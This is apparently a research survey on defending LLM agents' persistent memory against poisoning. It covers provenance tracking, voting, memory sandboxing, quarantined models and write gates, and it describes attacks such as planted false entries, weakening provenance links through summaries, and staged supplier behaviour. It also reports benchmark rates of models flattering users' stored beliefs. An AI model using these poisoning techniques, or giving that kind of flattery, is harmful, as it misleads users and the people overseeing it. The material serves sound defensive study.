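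An entry's untrusted origin is carried through a series of rewrites only if the weight of every link is above the threshold. Ouyang and Hou give an example in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the software ignores that link, finds no other source and treats the entry as trusted.

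In the main test of MemLineage, all three types of attack succeeded when there was no defence. Signatures alone stopped one type, and MemLineage stopped all three. But the test replayed fixed sequences of events without a language model, so it checks the logic of the rules and doesn't measure how often an attack would work in practice.

In tests with live models, GPT-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10. Neither took it with MemLineage, although with so few runs the true rates could be well above zero. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

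Derivation records can also allow some useful actions to go ahead. If an attacker's note changes the recipient of a payment and a trusted bill names the right one, MemLineage can use the recipient named on the bill instead. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, it completed nine of the intended actions, while a simpler rule that blocked any sensitive action while untrusted content was in view completed none.

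Louck argues that derivation records can't be enough, because an attacker can break the link between an entry and its source. Louck tested this with a simple rule in the style of MemLineage. When the rule treated entries with missing links as trusted, attacks succeeded 78% of the time through the agent's summaries and 74% of the time through trusted tools. Treating those entries as untrusted stopped the attacks through summaries, but attacks through tools still succeeded 74% of the time. It also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

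Ouyang and Hou acknowledge part of the problem and describe three ways an attacker who understands MemLineage could get a link ignored or left out. Stricter settings blocked all three in scripted tests. One of these settings refuses any sensitive action that relies on a memory with no recorded source. The same setting also blocks a reminder the user wrote directly, unless the user confirms it again.

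MemLineage's simplest method also partly solves the problem with summaries. It gives full weight to everything the agent had just retrieved, so rewording a page doesn't weaken the link to it. Louck's figure of 78% comes from a rule that loses the link during rewording, so it doesn't measure MemLineage with this method. The problem with trusted tools is harder to solve. Ouyang and Hou warn that a genuine tool can return content an attacker has influenced, but their safeguards work only if the software labels that content as untrusted.

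The two sides are closer than they appear. TMA-NM has to track which sources went into a summary, so it effectively needs a derivation record too. Louck accepts that derivation records would suffice if they also carried a fixed origin tag, but counts such a system as a version of TMA-NM.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Louck's, which is that derivation records fail when the software treats a missing link as proof of a clean origin, or treats a trusted tool's output as clean regardless of its inputs. The software can instead treat the data as untrusted in both cases, but then it will require confirmation more often.

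### Signatures and majority votes

A counterpart that does business with the agent does not need to forge anything, because the system accepts its messages in the normal way. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes such a counterpart from an attacker who breaks into the database.

Signatures protect against the break-in. The server signs each entry with a secret key when it writes it, and later ignores any entry without a valid signature. In 15 simulated company knowledge bases, this reduced the success rate of inserted entries from 93–100% to zero. Signatures don't protect against the supplier's claim, because the server would sign it like any other entry. Changing the key also makes all older entries unusable.

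For entries that arrive in the normal way, Sharma uses a vote. The system retrieves 20 entries, picks five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times, and a second model sorts the answers into correct, malicious or neither. The system returns an answer from the most common group.

If one of the 20 entries is malicious, it has a 5 in 20 chance of being in any one draw. To win a majority, it has to be in at least three of the five:

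10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

So the attack can succeed at most 10.4% of the time, even if the malicious entry misleads the model every time it appears in the context. Sharma measured 8.0% in 450 trials. In a separate test, where the agent itself wrote the malicious entry after requests from an attacker, the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The limit rises quickly with more malicious entries, as the same calculation shows:

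| Malicious entries among the 20 | Chance that a draw contains at least one | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 68% |

The guarantee therefore depends on Sharma's assumption that one attacker can write only a limited number of entries. The packaging agent's 20 best matches might all come from its only supplier, in which case a vote among them would not protect it.

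Each question also needs five answers and five judgements instead of one answer. On questions without an attack, the system was right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for signatures alone. The test setting also helps the defence, because the judging model has to recognize malicious answers and might have no way to do so outside a test. Grouping answers that mean the same thing could be enough for a vote, though.

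### Trust capped by source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a memory system that stores probabilities. For example, it might record that a person probably works at one company but possibly at another. Each new statement updates these probabilities, and reliable statements change them more than unreliable ones.

The system can estimate reliability from the wording, giving less weight to a hesitant statement than to a firm one. An attacker can exploit this simply by sounding sure. One confidently worded false statement got a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore uses

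reliability = the lower of the source's score and the wording's score

Under this rule, a statement's source limits how reliable it can be rated. A hesitant tone can lower the rating, but a confident tone can't raise it above that limit. When an attacker flooded the memory with repeated false statements, the rule kept the attack's success rate at 0%, compared with 100% for simple systems without it. The rule needs software that tracks a statement's source through summaries and tools, which Singh describes but did not build. Without that software, a statement would get past the rule if a summary or tool made it appear to come from a more trusted source.

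The cap on each statement's reliability, meaning the chance that it is right, also has to be low enough. In a simplified example, there are two possible answers and the agent is 90% sure of the true one. A single false statement that the agent assigned a reliability of 0.96 would raise its belief in the false answer from 10% to 73%. With a cap of 0.6, one statement would raise it only to 14%, but ten repetitions would raise it to 87% if the agent treated them as independent. With a cap of 0.5, the source's statements would have no effect, whether true or false, however often they were repeated.

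### True records and caps on influence

All these systems try to stop untrusted content from gaining authority it shouldn't have, but staged experience can steer an agent without gaining such authority. The following argument is an inference from how tags work, and none of the papers tests it.

A tag shows who supplied an entry, but not whether it is true or typical. The manufacturer's own warehouse software would record the supplier's three early deliveries, so those records would rightly get a trusted tag. A second trusted source, such as the accounts department, would confirm them. If an agent played against an extorter in the prisoner's dilemma, every score it wrote down would also rightly get a trusted tag.

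Capping each counterpart's influence could help here by limiting how much of a decision can rest on one party's words and conduct, however accurate the record. Suppose the agent has ten notes of paying the supplier €14.00 a case and two quotes from rivals at €11.00. A plain average puts the going rate at €13.50. If the supplier's notes can count for no more than half, the estimate drops to €12.50, and if they can count for no more than a third, it drops to €12.00. If cardboard really has become more expensive, the rivals' quotes should also rise, and so should the estimate.

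For this, each tag would have to name the counterpart, because a single untrusted level for all outside content can't show that ten notes trace back to one supplier. The tag would also have to stay attached when the agent merges those notes into one line. The manufacturer's own invoices and delivery records would need tags too, since the supplier's conduct shaped them. A supplier that trades under two names could still get around the cap unless the software links the names, which is the problem Louck's test of independence is meant to solve.

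A cap on weight is little help in judging the supplier's reliability, because all the evidence about that comes from dealings with the supplier. The agent could instead limit how much it risks on the basis of the record. If no order could be more than twice the largest one already completed, a supplier that started with 20 cases would have to fill orders for 40, 80, 160 and 320 before it could cheat on one for 640. That makes staging more expensive, but it also delays an honest supplier that could have delivered 640 cases in the first week.

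## Does keeping memories and contexts apart help?

A cap limits how much one supplier's records count, but the agent still reads them together with everyone else's. An operator can also keep the records apart with sandboxed memory, a store divided by counterpart, user or task so that what the agent learns in one compartment doesn't come up in another. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions, or hold new entries back until they've been checked.

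### Dividing the store

Sandboxing needs rules for both reading and writing. If the packaging agent buys from supplier A and sometimes asks supplier B for a quote, the rules might look like this:

| Session | What the agent can read | Where it can write |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with A | A's compartment, company policy | A's compartment |
| Bargaining with B | B's compartment, company policy | B's compartment |
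| Choosing a supplier | Prices and delivery records for both, company policy | The order record |
| Taking instructions from the manufacturer | Everything | Company policy |

The software should pick the compartment from something the counterpart can't easily change, such as the account that sent a message. If the model picked it after reading the message, the text could influence the choice.

Suppose A sends the document that names A as the sole approved source. The agent files the claim in A's compartment and may read it the next time it negotiates with A. It won't see the claim when it asks B for a quote or looks up which suppliers the company has approved. A also can't change the agent's notes about B or how the agent buys anything other than packaging.

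A can still influence the agent's dealings with A through its opening quotes and deliveries. Extortion would work as well as before, because the repeated prisoner's dilemma involves only two players.

Choosing between suppliers is harder, because the agent has to use information from each supplier's compartment. It could limit the comparison to fixed fields, such as price per case, delivery date and defect rate. A's arguments would then stay in A's compartment. The comparison would still include A's inflated price, but the agent would see it next to B's.

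Dividing memory in other ways gives less protection. If the agent has one compartment for everything about packaging, A can influence its dealings with B. If it has one for each user, A can't reach a colleague's agent but can affect everything this user's agent does. If it has one for each trading name, a supplier with two names would get two compartments and could use one name to support the other when the agent compares quotes.

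Yang and colleagues' results suggest how much separating applications could help. In their mixed series of tasks, at most about a third of the later tasks that a planted entry affected were outside the application it targeted. Even perfect separation would have protected only those tasks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one such design, IsolateGPT, which separates applications' contexts and controls what passes between them.

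*From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested separating memories by role. In the attacks it used, stored instructions change which tools an agent picks or the order of its steps in later, harmless tasks. Separation reduced these attacks but did not eliminate them. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes finer control, in which every memory entry has a label and highly sensitive entries never pass automatically from one agent to another.

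Dividing a store may also make each part easier to influence. Most of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested were most vulnerable when nearly empty, and every new compartment starts empty. Sunil and colleagues found that a few relevant honest records could defeat an attack, but A's compartment would contain none of B's prices, which could serve as such records. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a sandboxed store, so it is only a reason for caution.

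### A separate model for untrusted text

Sandboxing controls which notes the agent reads later. A quarantined context applies earlier, when a separate model call reads outside text and can pass on only restricted results, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.

The basic design is the dual-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model processes the user's request and selects actions, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools.

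For example, the manufacturer might ask for 200 cases if the price is below €11. The privileged model plans to fetch the supplier's email, have the quarantined model extract the price, and place the order if the price is below €11. The quarantined model reads the email and returns 10.80, which the software stores under a name such as "price". The privileged model uses that name in its plan without reading the email, so instructions hidden in the email can't reach it.

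But the agent may carry out the plan with a bad value. If the plan is to pay the account named on an invoice and the account number is false, the agent will send the money to the wrong place even though every step follows the user's request.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds protection against this. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a small program.
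2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs something from outside text.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks these records against that tool's policy. A payment policy might require the account number to come from a trusted source.

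These checks depend on developers writing a good policy for each tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, points out that untrusted data can still steer which branch of a program runs. If the program orders from A when the price is below €11 and otherwise asks B for a quote, A's price determines whether the program asks B. The interpreter can also leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

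*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model work one step at a time so it can react to what it finds. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may read it, and labels the planning model's context too. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES puts the untrusted parts in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

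The planning model can then pass the variable to another tool without opening it, or query a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but this makes its whole context untrusted. The software checks the labels before every tool call. It may allow a message with untrusted text if the choice of recipient was trusted, but block a bank transfer that the model requested after reading an untrusted email.

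Labels can also record how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text has no such limit. A policy could therefore let the agent act on the answer to "Does this email contain a meeting request?" but not on a paragraph from the same email.

### How many tasks still get done?

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, plus attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, using GPT-4o for both. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when there was no attack.

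| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with checks, recovering 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

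The protection comes from the checks. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Adding the checks reduced both numbers to zero, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. Many of the failed tasks were ones the policy was meant to block, such as reading a bill from a file and then paying it.

Later tests of CaMeL show a similar loss of completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29.9% of tasks without an attack and 31.0% with one. The paper's own defence, SecureClaw, completed about 61% and 57%. Because a rival's developers ran this comparison, it may not show CaMeL at its best. However, *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on three of the four settings and found that it completed only about a quarter to a half of the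 tasks, while fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded.

### Keeping the separation in later sessions

A quarantined context protects persistent memory only if the content it handles stays quarantined after being saved. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and saves the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay yesterday's invoice. If the planning model reads the saved details, an instruction hidden in the invoice can reach it.

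Their system, SPA, saves each result in three parts: the value itself, such as an account number; its labels; and a description of what the value is and which request produced it. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the descriptions, which show that a saved invoice exists. It writes a complete plan, and the software checks the labels before running any of it. The account number returns only when the plan runs, with Monday's label still attached. A summary by the quarantined model gets the labels of the text it came from, which prevents laundering through summaries.

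Girrens and Wang tested this using GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. They split each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests, with later ones depending on earlier results.

| Setup | Task success without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees saved values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

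Hiding the saved values had little downside. With label checks on, the agent still retrieved the right saved result in about 90% of the cases where one was available. The label checks themselves had a large downside, and almost no attacks remained for them to stop. The software had rejected the plan in two of the attacks counted as successful with label checks on, so the true success rate may be zero.

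Label checks may still be useful. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack mainly plants instructions in tool results and only weakly tests material that lies dormant in memory. The label should matter most for dormant material, such as a false account number that sits in memory until Tuesday, and their results are weak evidence of how often the checks would catch it.

### Why an agent can still believe a false value

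Restricting what untrusted text can do doesn't make the text true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that gets the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the planning model then sends to the right person, as the user asked. A stricter policy could require the content of the sent message to come from trusted sources too, but then the agent couldn't summarize outside email.

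Karunanidhi makes the same point about memory. Systems such as CaMeL limit what untrusted data may cause, but an agent can believe a false statement without breaking any rule about control. If the supplier's email falsely claims that the market price of packaging is €14, the quarantined model can correctly extract 14.00, and the software can correctly label it as untrusted when storing it. The agent may still tell the manufacturer that €14 is a normal price, and the manufacturer may approve the order.

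Restricting a quarantined model's answer to a number or a yes or no doesn't help much against gradual steering either. The extorter in the prisoner's dilemma needs to send only one bit per round, by cooperating or defecting, and the packaging supplier needs to send little more than a weekly price. The quarantined model could remove every excuse and sales pitch and still pass on everything the supplier needs to steer the agent.

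### Checking entries before saving them

A write gate is a check that new content must pass before the agent stores it. The check can cover more than the form of the text, for example whether the source is known, whether the content contradicts existing notes and what harm it could do.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested write gates against an attack they call GhostWriter. An outsider sends an office assistant an email or calendar invitation containing false or harmful information, such as a new address for a colleague. The assistant saves this information, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

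The study tested five memory systems, including Letta, Mem0 and A-MEM, in 16 scenarios with four models. Each agent had already processed 32 ordinary emails and calendar events from a simulated working week. On average, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks, was affected least, at 28% to 63% depending on the model, possibly because it treats its memories more as examples than as established facts.

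The defence, AM-Sentry, has three write gates. The simplest asks a language model whether the entry is likely to be useful. The middle one has the model score four features from 0 to 1 and then combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

Type is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a plain fact. Origin is 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. The gate accepts an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6.

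An instruction from an untrusted sender has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the gate rejects it. An instruction from a supplier with the same standing as a client scores 0.5 and gets through if it seems useful. If the model classifies the sole-source claim as a fact, the claim's vulnerability is zero. These scores help explain why the middle gate still admitted most attacks.

The strictest gate uses a checklist of seven items, including possible harm, source, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. It rejects an entry outright if the score for possible harm is bad enough. A second model then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first model. AM-Sentry can also screen memories again when the agent retrieves them.

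These are the results for attacks worded as facts or polite requests:

| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest gate: planted entries stored | 15% | 77% |
| Strictest gate and retrieval screen: attacks that changed behaviour | below 12% | 20% |

The small Llama model did poorly with the long checklist, and the retrieval screen made up for much of this. A gate that relies on a model's judgement is evidently limited by that model's ability.

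Agents lost little usefulness in most tests. With A-MEM, the strictest gate or the retrieval screen lowered agents' scores by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones. ExpeL lost more as the gates became stricter, and results with Llama varied widely. Torres and colleagues wrote the test themselves around one invented week, so it can't show whether a gate would discard something a user needs months later. Their attackers also didn't know about the defence or try to get around it.

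Like CURATOR, even the strictest gate would probably accept an accurate note about a staged early delivery.

### Asking the user

An operator could have the user confirm new memory entries instead of letting a model decide. This works well for a changed bank account, because the user can phone the supplier on a known number. It works less well for a claim that cardboard prices have risen, because the user may be no better able to judge it than the agent.

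The number of requests matters too. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent saves 20 entries a week from outside sources, and two of the 1,040 it saves in a year are malicious. If it asks the user to approve every entry, about one request in 520 will be for a malicious one. If it asks only about changes to payment details, approved suppliers and standing instructions, it might make one request a week. If both malicious entries are among those changes, the proportion rises to about one in 26, which gives the user more reason to pay attention.

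The agent could also save everything and ask only before it acts, but this may not spare the user much effort. In Girrens and Wang's test with successive requests, label checks stopped about 45% of all runs. If the agent had asked for permission instead, the user would have had to answer a question in each of those runs. Girrens and Wang suggest setting requirements for individual fields, so that a payment needs a trusted account number but can include an untrusted description. This should mean fewer questions, but they haven't tested it.

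### What separation costs the user

Separation also blocks information that the user would want the agent to use in other contexts. If a user mentions a nut allergy while planning dinner, an assistant that keeps meals and travel apart may later book a flight without requesting a suitable meal. A user with five preferences that each matter in six compartments would have to state them 30 times in total instead of five.

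Sharing everything also has drawbacks. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a chat assistant sees all of a user's memories in every conversation, with no attacker involved. The benchmark has 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 cases, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life could leak into the answer. Another 200 test for sycophancy, where the model goes along with the user's stored beliefs when it should give an objective answer. The last 100 contain memories that the model should use, so a model can't do well by ignoring its memory.

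Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. The median model failed to use helpful memories properly in 16.5% of cases. These results are for some of the models:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |

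The first two rates are high partly because each model answered three times and failed the case if any answer was bad. If errors were independent, a model that went wrong in 22% of its answers would fail about 53% of cases. To fail 97.8%, it would have to go wrong in about 72% of its answers. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues also used a search process to find cases that made models fail, so ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer problems. The models were current around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

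Memory seems to cause much of the problem. Swapping in memories from other cases at random reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and turning memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially.

They then tried filtering the memories before the model saw them, which is the closest test here of how much separation reduces personalization. One filter kept only memories similar enough to the question, and the other used a separate model to pick the relevant ones. The table gives average failure rates.

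| Filter | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | about 20% |
| Strict similarity threshold | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Separate model chooses | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict threshold stopped leakage by keeping out nearly everything, including what the user needed. The separate model struck a better balance between preventing leakage and keeping useful material, but it still let through most of the leakage. Fixed compartments might do better or worse than either filter, depending on how well their boundaries match the divisions in the user's life.

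An operator can reduce the need for users to repeat information by adding a small shared profile that every compartment can read but only the user can change. It could hold a nut allergy, a delivery address and a preferred language, each of which the user would state once. A supplier couldn't add anything to it. The weakness is that the assistant would have to ask the user before adding a preference it had noticed.

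Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that a good model can ignore many irrelevant memories and still use nearly all the helpful ones. Sycophancy is harder to prevent with compartments, because the belief that biases an answer often belongs to the same subject as the question. For example, a user's conviction about an investment would be stored in the finance compartment, so the assistant would read it whenever the user asked about money.
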